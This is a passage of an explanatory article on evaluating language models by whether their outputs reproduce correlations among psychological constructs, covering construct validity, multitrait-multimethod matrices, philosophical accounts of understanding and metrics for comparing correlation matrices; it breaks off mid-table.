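# Judging model understanding by the relations among constructs instead of item accuracy

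## Item accuracy, constructs and the relations among them

Researchers usually test what a language model understands by asking it questions and counting the correct answers. Each question or task is an *item*, and the model's *item accuracy* is the share of its answers that match the correct answer or the answer a real person gave. Another kind of test examines how answers are related. People who report more anxiety tend to report less resilience, and people who are satisfied with their lives tend to call themselves happy. The researcher checks whether the model's output contains the same relations at about the same strength. The idea comes from psychologists, who used it in the 1950s to judge whether a test of anxiety measures anxiety when nobody has a sure way of finding out how anxious a person is.

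Relations are scored separately from item accuracy because a model can do well on every question and still get the relations among the questions wrong.

### A model that always answers yes

Suppose 1,000 people answer two yes/no questions, 800 answer yes to each, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5. Then 720 people must answer yes to both questions, 80 only to the first, 80 only to the second, and 120 to neither. So 90% of the people who answer yes to the first question also answer yes to the second, compared with 40% of those who answer no to the first.

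A model that predicts yes for every person on both questions is right 80% of the time on each. But it gives all 1,000 people the same pair of answers, so its predictions contain no relation between the two questions.

The arithmetic makes this plain. A *correlation* is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far two quantities rise and fall together over a set of cases, here people. For two yes/no questions it is

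r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering yes to each question and p₁₂ is the share answering yes to both. In the human data the top line is 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08 and the bottom line is 0.16, which gives 0.5. For the always-yes model both lines are zero, and the correlation has no value.

Another imaginary model answers yes for a random 80% of people on each of the two questions, choosing the people independently each time. Yet another shuffles the 1,000 real pairs of answers among the people, keeping each pair together.

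| Model | Expected accuracy on each item | Share of yes answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 80% | 100% | none |
| Random yes, each question separately | 68% | 80% | 0 |
| Real pairs, dealt out at random | 68% | 80% | 0.5 |

The always-yes model has the highest item accuracy. The random model matches the *marginal distribution* of each question, meaning how often each answer occurs regardless of the answers to other questions, but it has no relation between the questions. The dealing model shows that a model can reproduce that relation exactly without having any information about a particular person.

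Real models can fail in the same way as the random model. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) point out in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* that a simulator which predicts life satisfaction and happiness separately can get the share of satisfied people and the share of happy people right while failing to reproduce which answers come from the same person. On an international survey of teachers, models they trained on one question at a time came close to the human answer rates. They also compared Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that normally lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strongly the items of one questionnaire vary together. The models' alpha was off by 0.64 to 0.83 on average.

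Bringing a model's answers to individual questions closer to people's may not bring the correlations among those answers closer too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model answer like a given social group on the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Additional training on text by members of the group matched the human answer rates better. Instructing the model to answer as a member of the group matched the human correlations slightly better, though neither method matched them closely. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the same survey and identified the model and settings whose answers were closest to the American ones, question by question. Their correlations differed more from the American correlations than those of any two national populations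 in the study differed from each other.

### Constructs and latent variables

Psychologists seldom care about a single item for its own sake. They ask "Do you often feel tense?" to learn about anxiety, and they ask several such questions because each one alone measures it poorly. Anxiety and reasoning ability are *constructs*, attributes that researchers do not observe directly but infer from several measures.

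A statistical model represents a construct as a *latent variable*, a quantity that has no column in the data but is meant to account for the correlations among the columns. Suppose anxiety correlates at 0.7 with each of two questionnaire items and nothing else connects them. The items should then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A researcher works in the opposite direction, observing the 0.49 and inferring that the items share something. That something might be anxiety, a general gloominess, or a habit of agreeing with whatever the questionnaire states, and the data do not determine which.

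### Validating a test without a criterion

In the first half of the twentieth century, the standard way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, an outside fact that the tester wanted to predict. For example, if scores on a block-stacking test predict good work, the test is valid for an employer's purpose, even though the employer doesn't care about block stacking itself.

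Checking a test against a criterion does not work for something like anxiety or rigidity, because the criterion is as doubtful as the test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a researcher who uses a psychiatrist's rating to check whether a sign in a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That may be no better a sample of rigidity than the drawing test is. The researcher could check the psychiatrist against a better criterion, but that criterion would need checking too, and so on without end. To address this problem, the paper sets out *construct validity*, a new term from an American Psychological Association committee that worked on test standards between 1950 and 1954 and included both men.

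Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an invented test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, since it might equally measure academic ambition. Test X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly people think while receiving electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state score highest of four groups. The test has next to no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values, which makes it hard to maintain that it measures ambition. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety rests on all these results together, including the near-zero correlations, and no single one is the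 criterion.

The theory behind the example is the *nomological network*, from the Greek for "lawful": the set of lawful relations that link a construct to other constructs and to observations. The laws may be statistical ("anxious people tend to sweat more under threat"), and at least some must involve observable things. Cronbach and Meehl hold that these laws also give the construct its meaning, so we make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. Learning more about anxiety means adding to its network or making the relations in it more definite. They accept that psychologists do not yet know precisely what anxiety is, because they know only some of the laws.

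Relational tests of language models are appealing if a construct's meaning lies in its relations to other constructs. On this view, a model that reproduces how anxiety relates to other constructs has reproduced something close to the meaning of "anxiety", and a high score on separate anxiety questions is weaker evidence. However, whether reproducing these relations amounts to understanding them is disputable, and rival theories of validity reject this account of meaning.

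Temperature shows how a network can come to rely less on the observations it began with. People first judged heat by touch. The mercury column agreed roughly with touch, but it also gave different observers the same reading and made other regularities, such as melting points, tidier. Kinetic theory later explained why. By then touch, the original criterion, had become a minor one, and disagreement with someone's hand no longer counted against a thermometer.

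A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If test X turned out to be unrelated to sweating, the test might not measure anxiety, the theory that anxious people sweat might be wrong, or the experiment might have been a poor one. Cronbach and Meehl give no rule for choosing among these explanations, but they say that a researcher who changes the theory to fit the result must then collect fresh data. They also say that many successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than predictions about similar ones. They distrust a single figure for construct validity and prefer bounds. For example, if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity.

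One case in the paper closely resembles the always-yes model. Psychologists had been measuring empathy by how well a judge could predict the questionnaire answers of someone the judge had briefly observed. A mathematical analysis found that the scores depended on several of the judge's habits that affect how he sees anyone, so a high score was not evidence that he understood the particular person he had observed. The same objection, now seventy years old, applies to item accuracy when the judge is a language model.

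Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, a textbook page on research methods, grants that the network may serve as a philosophical foundation but finds no usable procedure in it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers followed the advice to quantify validity this way, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown. Relations still have a formal role in validation. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, lists five sources of evidence for what a score means. Two of them concern relations: the internal structure of a test and its correlations with other variables. Correlations cannot supply the other three: the content of the items, the process that produces the responses, and the consequences of using the scores.

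### Several traits, several methods

Four years after the network was proposed, Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They called every test a "trait-method unit" because a score always reflects both the trait a test is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire on anxiety and another on loneliness may correlate because the two traits go together, or because some people tick the dramatic answer on any questionnaire. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with only one trait or one method. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked them to measure at least two traits by at least two methods, as different from each other as possible, and to print all the correlations in one table.

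The example below uses invented numbers for two traits, anxiety and sociability, each measured by two methods, self-report and peer ratings. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. A measure's *reliability* is the share of variation in its scores that is not random measurement error.

| | Anxiety, self-report | Sociability, self-report | Anxiety, peer rating | Sociability, peer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
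| Anxiety, self-report | (0.88) | | | |
| Sociability, self-report | −0.40 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, peer rating | 0.55 | −0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Sociability, peer rating | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.45 | (0.82) |

*Convergent validity* is evidence that measures of the same or closely related constructs correlate strongly. Here, self-ratings and peer ratings correlate at 0.55 for anxiety and 0.60 for sociability. This agreement is some evidence of validity because people and their peers see different things and have different reasons to misreport.

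*Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different constructs correlate less strongly, in absolute value, than measures of the same one. Self-reported anxiety correlates at 0.55 with peer-rated anxiety and only at −0.20 with peer-rated sociability, so the two anxiety measures share something specific to anxiety. Campbell and Fiske add the harder requirement that the 0.55 also exceed the correlations between different traits within one method, which it does, since those are −0.40 and −0.45. Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of relations whichever method is used. With two traits there is little pattern to compare, but all four correlations between anxiety and sociability are negative.

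A *method effect* is correlation that arises because two measures share a format or procedure, whatever they measure. The correlations between anxiety and sociability are −0.40 and −0.45 when one method supplies both scores, and −0.20 and −0.15 when two methods do. The same-method correlations are stronger by about 0.25, probably because of something like a wish to look good, which lowers reported anxiety and raises reported sociability. A habit of agreeing with every statement would instead raise both scores, hiding a real negative relation.

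A researcher who had only the self-report column would have estimated the relation between anxiety and sociability at −0.40, about twice what the mixed comparisons support. Campbell and Fiske describe a worse case, in which a theory predicts that trait A goes with B but not with C, and the researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour. The results then appear to confirm the theory, but only because A and B share a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted evidence that the measures work before anyone tests relations among constructs. This is stricter than Cronbach and Meehl's approach, which tests the measures and the theory together. Shared methods also matter for language models, which often answer every questionnaire in the same format and sometimes in the same conversation.

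When Campbell and Fiske rearranged published studies into such tables, most looked far worse than the invented table. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. Scores for the same four traits from a word-association test correlated with those ratings at 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings largely measured how much the children liked each other, or something equally general.

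Campbell and Fiske's best data came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who had rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits after living together for six days. Even in these data, self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of talkativeness (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of assertiveness (0.46). But the relations among traits were similar in the two sets of ratings. Campbell and Fiske listed the correlation for each of the 231 pairs of traits in the self-ratings, did the same for the teammates' ratings, and found that the two lists correlated at 0.84. When they used only correlations between a self-rating and a teammate's rating, so that no single rater's habits could account for them, the figure was 0.63. Many studies of language models make essentially the same comparison, with a model in place of one set of raters.

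### What the correlations run over

Every correlation is computed over a set of cases, and research on language models uses three kinds: the wording of the questions, people whom one model simulates, and different models. Studies that look alike, each with a model and a table of correlations, may therefore be testing unrelated claims.

When researchers work from wording, the model reads two questions and estimates how strongly people's answers to them correlate, without role-playing a respondent or filling in a questionnaire. In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, Hommel and Arslan trained a model to do this from the text of survey items alone and compared its estimates with correlations from real respondents. The always-yes failure cannot arise in its original form, because the model estimates the relation directly, but the model may instead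 be judging how similar the two sentences sound.

Researchers can simulate a sample of people by having one model write many sets of answers, each for a different described person, and computing correlations across the sets. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, did this for psychological traits and compared the results with human data. The always-yes failure is a risk here, because a model that gives everyone much the same answers leaves little variation to correlate. Not all studies of simulated people correlate across described individuals. Libovický describes no individual people and treats repeated runs of one model as respondents. Williams and colleagues correlate average answers across ten social groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Correlations across group averages can differ from correlations across individuals, even in sign, so a model could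 do well on one and badly on the other.

Judging a model by item accuracy or by the relations among constructs tests its knowledge of people, not whether it is itself anxious or sociable. A model could score perfectly on either test without having any traits.

Correlations across different models, with each model treated as one test-taker, test what benchmarks measure (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and adapted Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the results. The models' ranking on one benchmark meant to measure social bias was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that it measures social bias. This result is little evidence of how well any one of the 53 models understands bias,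 because each model has only one score per benchmark, and a correlation across models can't be computed from a single model.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that researchers write down the relations they expect among constructs before they build a benchmark. In his example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores across models and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. He takes these expectations from research on humans and concedes that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in language models. A mismatch could therefore mean that either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, though he thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first.

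Researchers can apply the same procedure to personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares a new questionnaire for language models with an established one for humans, using answers from 25 models. Because both are questionnaires, any agreement between them could partly be a method effect.

Treating models as test-takers also raises a sampling problem that is milder in human studies. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that factor analysis, the usual technique for finding which measures group together, needs a sample from some population, and that it is unclear what population a set of language models represents. Many models are also closely related, and two sizes of the same model are hardly independent test-takers. Desai and colleagues drew their 53 models from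 31 families and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single models.

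## Whether preserved relations are evidence of understanding

Written out in full, the case for treating preserved relations as a sign of understanding goes like this:

1. To understand a domain is, at least in part, to grasp how its elements depend on one another.
2. A system that grasps this will reproduce the relations in its outputs.
3. Researchers can rule out other explanations of why the relations appear there.
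4. So preserved relations in a model's outputs are evidence that it understands the domain.

Evidence is weaker than proof, and probability theory gives it an exact sense. When a model passes a relational test, the odds that it understands go up by the factor

P(pass | the model understands) / P(pass | the model does not understand)

Suppose that models that understand how people's traits go together would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and that models that don't would pass it 60% of the time because the wording of the questions gives much of the pattern away. Someone who initially thought a model was as likely to understand as not should be 60% confident that it understands after seeing it pass. If a better test cut the second pass rate to 10%, a pass would justify 90% confidence. The claim that a system that understands the relations will reproduce them concerns the first pass rate,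 while ruling out rival explanations lowers the second.

### Understanding as a grasp of relations

A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain, but it is harder to imagine understanding something in such isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a spilled cup of coffee. To understand why it spilled, we connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table.

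The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig holds that grasping "relations between items of information" is central to understanding. He means explanatory and conceptual connections, which he likens to the coherence of a set of beliefs. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, locates the relations outside the mind. He argues that a person who understands something primarily grasps the causal relationships that hold in the world, or more broadly the relationships that determine what could and could not happen.

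Catherine Elgin and several other philosophers think this grasp brings abilities that merely accepting true statements does not. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate which other parts a change in one part will affect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm's later work compares such a grasp to a map whose points are variables. Someone who has fully absorbed the map can work out how a change at one point will spread to the others. By this standard, a person who understands anxiety should be able to say what will probably happen to a patient's sleep if a treatment lowers the anxiety, and what will stay the same.

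A correlation doesn't show what causes it. Anxiety and poor sleep correlate if worry keeps people awake, if tiredness makes them worry, or if a stressful job does both. A model could get the correlation right and still be wrong about what treatment would do. Entire causal models can disagree in this way and imply the same correlations. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that statistical relations matter for explanation because they are evidence of causal ones. If so, a model that reproduces the correlations has the evidence a scientist would start from, but may not have inferred the causes.

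Preserved relations come closer to understanding on Kvanvig's account, which also counts conceptual connections. A model whose answers about anxiety fit its answers about resilience has at least the kind of consistency he describes.

Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan doubt that understanding involves any special ability. Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes ability too. For example, a driver knows that the light is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been green. If they are right, the contrast between item accuracy and relations is weaker. A question such as "How strongly does anxiety correlate with resilience?" also has a correct answer, and a relational test could be little more than a long list of such questions. The test goes beyond item accuracy only where the model has to use a relation that it could not simply recall.

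Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding depends on how someone came by an accurate grasp. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and holds that the reader may still come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard objects that understanding has to come from a reliable source or method. Language models have probably read many published tables of correlations, but that alone should not disqualify them on either view, because students learn from published tables too. Memorisation is still a rival explanation to understanding, because a model could repeat a table without being able to do anything else with it.

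### Three accounts of validity

A relational test measures how well two sets of correlations agree. Whether it also measures understanding is a question of validity, and psychologists have given three main accounts of what validity is. Freiesleben compares these accounts and asks which one suits research on the abilities of language models.

On Cronbach and Meehl's *nomological* account, a test is valid for a construct if its correlations with other tests match the relations that the theory gives for the construct. Borsboom (2003), in his dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, illustrates this with two diagrams, one above the other. In the upper diagram, intelligence is associated with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. In the lower one, an IQ test correlates at 0.5 with a knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. On this account, the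 test's validity consists in the match between the two diagrams.

The *inferential* account comes from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing. They ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions and decisions that people base on a score. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, also includes the social consequences of using the score. On this account, the same match could be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a company that wants to remove redundant questions before a survey needs simulated correlations that are roughly right, but it does not need to know whether the model understands anything.

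Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. This is close to a rejection of relational tests. Under this causal account, a researcher who wants to measure understanding would have to show that models differ in understanding and that those differences cause the differences in how well the correlations match.

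Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. He finds the causal one too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways we associate with reasoning. He argues that researchers who look inside models for the parts responsible for their behaviour have mostly found parts for narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. A defender of the causal account could reply that we should then stop ascribing such abilities to models, but Freiesleben thinks we would lose a useful way of describing and predicting what models do. The defender could instead identify an ability with the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task does not cause its behaviour on another, so this leaves only a pattern of associations, much as in the nomological account.

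Freiesleben objects that the inferential account offers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Freiesleben therefore treats the network as a middle position, with more content than an argument about uses and fewer commitments about what exists inside a model.

His argument is about abilities such as reasoning, and applying it to simulated questionnaires takes an extra step. If anxiety, resilience and loneliness are related in a model's simulated people just as they are in real people, that helps to show that the simulated anxiety scores behave like anxiety scores. It does not relate the model's *understanding* of anxiety to any other construct. To do that, researchers would have to compare many models and show that those with better-matching correlations also do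 better at other tasks that go with understanding, such as explaining why two traits are related or predicting the effect of a treatment. They would also have to show that the match is more than a by-product of how well a model follows instructions.

### Borsboom's objection and Freiesleben's reply

Borsboom argues that networks of relations in psychology are too loose to pick out a single attribute. Many things other than intelligence go with more general knowledge and less crime, probably including years of schooling. He calls these networks "nomological sketchwork". If the observed relations match the predicted ones, that supports the theory, and if they clash badly, something is wrong somewhere, but in his view neither result settles what the test measures.

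Freiesleben answers that the looseness is a practical problem. Psychologists can ask only so much of the same volunteers, whereas giving a language model another fifty tasks is easy. The number of relations grows quickly, from 45 correlations among 10 constructs to 1,225 among 50, but these correlations are not all independent tests. For example, if similar wording is enough to predict nearly all of them, adding constructs makes the test longer but not much harder to pass for the wrong reason.

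Tighter networks would not answer Borsboom's deeper objection that "Correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but they are still different things. Similarly, more training text might improve both a language model's correlations and its understanding of people, so that one predicts the other well across models. The correlations would then be a useful sign of understanding, but they would no longer be one after a change that improved only the correlations.

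Freiesleben concedes that coherence between theory and data falls short of Borsboom's causal standard. He argues that if causal structures produce the scores, their observable consequences will include systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary for meeting that standard. If there are no such structures, agreement still, in his view, partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

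The claim of necessity is nearly right. The exception is when causes cancel out, which is presumably rare. If a demanding job makes people anxious but also pays well enough to calm them, job demands and anxiety may not correlate at all. However, an argument that a model understands needs more than partial justification for a vocabulary. It may be convenient to say that a model "reasons" because its scores are related to one another as a reasoner's would be, but this is compatible with many views about what produces the scores.

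### Perfect correlations without understanding

In the earlier example, 80% of 1,000 people answer yes to each question, with 720 answering yes to both and 120 to neither. Now imagine a model that gives the opposite of every person's real answer. It answers yes to both questions for 120 people and no to both for 720, and the correlation is

r = (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

exactly as in the real data, although the model is wrong about every person on every question.

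This is a general property of correlations. For any two sets of answers X and Y,

corr(a + bX, c + dY) = corr(X, Y)

as long as b and d have the same sign. Reversing every answer on a five-point scale turns each X into 6 − X and each Y into 6 − Y, so b and d are both −1 and nothing changes. The same holds for fifty questions, and a factor analysis of the reversed answers finds the same groups of items. A model that describes calm people as anxious and tough people as fragile would pass. So would one that makes everybody half a point more agreeable to every statement, provided nobody hits the end of the scale.

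Whether the model that reverses its answers lacks understanding depends on why it reverses them. A person who took 1 to mean "strongly agree" when it meant "strongly disagree" would give the same answers and might still understand anxiety very well. Item accuracy is misleading here too, since a score of zero could come from a single misreading of the scale.

The earlier model that dealt out real pairs of answers at random could do the same with complete answer sheets, ignoring the names on them. This shuffling would preserve every correlation, every answer rate and any more complicated pattern among the answers. Researchers compute factor structures and path models from the sheets without using the names, so no refinement of those methods would reveal the shuffling. Even a file of stored questionnaires, which understands nothing, could pass every test of this sort.

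Both tricks become detectable once the researcher includes a variable the model did not generate. Suppose each person's description states whether they have a diagnosed anxiety disorder, and that in reality the diagnosis correlates at 0.2 with answering yes to either question.

| Answers | Correlation between the questions | Share of yes answers | Correlation with the diagnosis | Correct answers |
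|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.5 | 80% | 0.2 | 100% |
| All reversed | 0.5 | 20% | −0.2 | 0% |
| Sheets shuffled | 0.5 | 80% | about 0 | about 68% |

Answer rates alone would have revealed the reversal here, but not if half the people had answered yes to each question, because the rate would still have been half after the reversal. The correlation with the diagnosis reveals the reversal in either case.

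Low accuracy about individuals does not by itself show poor understanding. An epidemiologist may know exactly how anxiety and sleep are related in a population without being able to predict how a particular person will answer. The evidence against the shuffling model is that it had relevant information about each person and did not use it.

### Understanding without the correlations

A relational test built on role-play requires a model to act on a relation, which is a separate skill from explaining it. An experienced clinical psychologist knows that anxious people tend to be less resilient. But if she had to fill in 500 questionnaires as 500 different people, she would probably get bored, fall back on a few stock characters and make the relation too strong, or forget by the fortieth question what she answered to the third. The correlations in her questionnaires would reveal little about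 what she knows. Conversely, expert chick sorters can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how.

With language models, the procedure alone can hide knowledge. Suppose a model gets a short description of a person and answers each question in a separate conversation. It cannot see its earlier answers, so any relation between two answers has to come through the description, D:

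cov(X, Y) = cov(E[X | D], E[Y | D])

where E[X | D] is the average answer of people who fit the description. If the description accounts for 20% of the variation in each of two traits, the correlation between the answers cannot be stronger than √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2 in either direction. The human correlation might be −0.5. A model with perfect knowledge of people, giving each possible answer as often as real people who fit the description do, would therefore fail the test.

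In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, models from 2022 and 2023, fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire, both in separate conversations and in a single one. In most of the trials, each model answered as 100 imaginary people with descriptions such as "I love to hike." Human answers to this questionnaire fall into five groups, one for each broad trait. No model's answers separated cleanly into these groups under any procedure. Without the descriptions or anything in their place, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis.

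Sühr and colleagues also measured each model's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, by comparing its answers to items such as "I am extraverted" with its answers to opposite items such as "I am introverted". A respondent who always fully agrees would score 4 on this measure. The average among about a million people was close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models about 1.5. These scores are weak evidence that the models did not know that introverts and extraverts are opposites. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire does not measure the same thing in models as in people, which leaves open what the models knew.

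Freiesleben connects this kind of ambiguity with the Duhem–Quine problem in the philosophy of science. A prediction follows from several assumptions together, so when it fails, logic does not determine which assumption to give up. If a language model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, the benchmarks may be poor, or the theory linking the two abilities may not hold for language models. Changing the theory also changes what the researcher means by "reasoning". With simulated questionnaires, the problem may also lie in, for example, the role-play instructions or the human sample that supplied the target correlations.

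A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against understanding than it seems, because a model may know the relations but be unable to act them out. On the better test, 10% of models without understanding would pass. If 90% of models with understanding would pass, a failure should lower the probability that a model understands from 50% to 10%. If only half of them would pass, the same failure should lower it only to about 36%.

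### What a relational test needs before it bears on understanding

The easiest improvement is to ask for the same relations in more than one way. A model can estimate a correlation directly, explain why two traits go together, and fill in questionnaires while role-playing described people. If it does well on the first two and badly on the third, the role-play probably caused the errors. Some facts in the descriptions should come from outside the model, so that evaluators can detect reversed or shuffled answers.

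Results should also hold under changes that are irrelevant to the construct. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the options of a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. He proposes that anyone who claims a model simulates people should show that its responses match theirs across prompt formats, tasks and human populations. Questionnaires that mix statements with their opposites provide a related check, since they reveal a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

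To test rival explanations, a researcher needs to know how well a method without understanding would reproduce the correlations found in humans. One baseline predicts them only from how similarly the questions are worded, and another only from how desirable the traits sound. Lin warns that models trained to be agreeable may endorse nearly every flattering statement, merging different traits into a single factor. Being calm and being resilient both sound good, so a model could relate them correctly by tracking desirability alone. The informative cases are those where a baseline gets the human correlation wrong, such as when two admirable traits rarely occur together.

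To rule out memorisation, a test must use relations that the model cannot have read about. Lin notes that items from well-known personality questionnaires appear word for word in text collected from the web. New questionnaires, given to people after the model's training ended, avoid this problem. They are also closer to testing a mechanic on an unfamiliar engine.

None of these controls reaches the part of understanding that Grimm stresses, which is knowing how a change in one thing affects the others. To test that, researchers have to change something and see whether the model's answers change correctly. They can ask about the effects of treatments whose results are known from experiments. They can also change the population. Suppose anxiety and resilience correlate at −0.5 among adults in general, and the researcher asks for a group whose anxiety varies only half as much, such as patients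 at one clinic. If the underlying relation is a straight line with the same scatter all along it, the correlation in the group should be

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = −0.25 / √0.8125 ≈ −0.28

where r is the original correlation and u, here 0.5, is the group's spread in anxiety divided by the general population's. A model that has only memorised the published figure will still produce −0.5.

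## How agreement between two sets of correlations is measured

To compare the relations in real people's questionnaire scores with those in a language model's simulated scores, researchers do what Campbell and Fiske did with their two sets of trait ratings:

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of variables in the human data and put the results in a square table, the *correlation matrix*. Do the same for the model's data.
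2. Copy the entries above the diagonal of each matrix into a list, keeping the pairs in the same order. The diagonal holds each variable's correlation with itself, which is always 1, and the entries below it repeat those above. With p variables, that leaves p(p − 1)/2 correlations.
3. Compare the two lists.

Including the diagonal would overstate the model's agreement with humans, because those entries are always 1 in both matrices. Comparing the remaining correlations is difficult because two lists can agree in one respect and differ in another. In the invented example below, each of the model's correlations is 1.4 times the human one, so the order is the same but the sizes differ.

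| Pair | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and loneliness | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Anxiety and resilience | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| Anxiety and curiosity | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Loneliness and resilience | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| Loneliness and curiosity | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| Resilience and curiosity | 0.30 | 0.42 |

### Pattern, sign and strength

Let y stand for the human correlations, x for the model's, and K for the number of pairs, here six. *Pattern agreement* is the correlation between the two lists:

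P = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Multiplying a whole list by a positive number doesn't change P, so P is exactly 1 in the example. Some researchers instead use a rank correlation, which applies the same formula to the ranks of the entries, from most negative to most positive. The rank correlation is also 1 here, and would stay at 1 even if some of the model's correlations were exaggerated more than others, as long as their order stayed the same.

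*Sign agreement* is the share of pairs for which x and y are both positive or both negative. In the example, it is 100%. The sign of a very weak correlation depends largely on chance, so *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) also reports sign agreement for only the pairs whose human correlation is stronger than 0.05.

The *amplification slope* k comes from a regression of the model's correlations on the human ones:

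k = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(y − ȳ)² = P · sₓ / s_y

where sₓ and s_y are the standard deviations of the two lists. A slope above 1, such as the 1.42 that *From Five Dimensions to Many* reports for one model, means that relations are exaggerated. But k mixes exaggeration with pattern agreement. If a model's correlations are twice as spread out as the human ones and P is only 0.5, then k is 1 and gives no hint of exaggeration.

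*Mean absolute error* is the average gap between the two lists:

A = (1/K) Σ|x − y|

The error is 0.12 in the example. It counts the gap between 0.10 and 0.15 the same as the gap between 0.90 and 0.95, although raising a correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly halves the variation in one variable that the other leaves unexplained. As a check, Robinson also computes the error after applying Fisher's transformation, atanh(r), which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. The first gap stays at about 0.05, and the second becomes 0.36.

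Researchers can also describe each matrix separately. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the variables that captures the most variation. Its share of the total variance is λ₁/p, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix and p is the number of variables. The share is 1/p when the variables are uncorrelated and 100% when they all correlate perfectly, so it measures how strongly the variables vary together. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* uses this share to compare the opinions of simulated and real Americans. In the four-variable example, the share is 48% for the humans and 58% for the model.

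Any of these measures can look good for a bad model. The next table adds three more imaginary ones:

- One adds 0.25 to every correlation.
- One mixes up anxiety and curiosity.
- One knows only that anxiety and loneliness sound bad while resilience and curiosity sound good. It gives every pair a correlation of 0.30 if the two traits are on the same side and −0.30 if they are not.

| Model | P | Matching signs | k | A | First-component share (human: 48%) |
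|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 1.4 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 58% |
| Adds 0.25 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 43% |
| Mixes up two traits | −0.63 | 2 of 6 | −0.63 | 0.47 | 48% |
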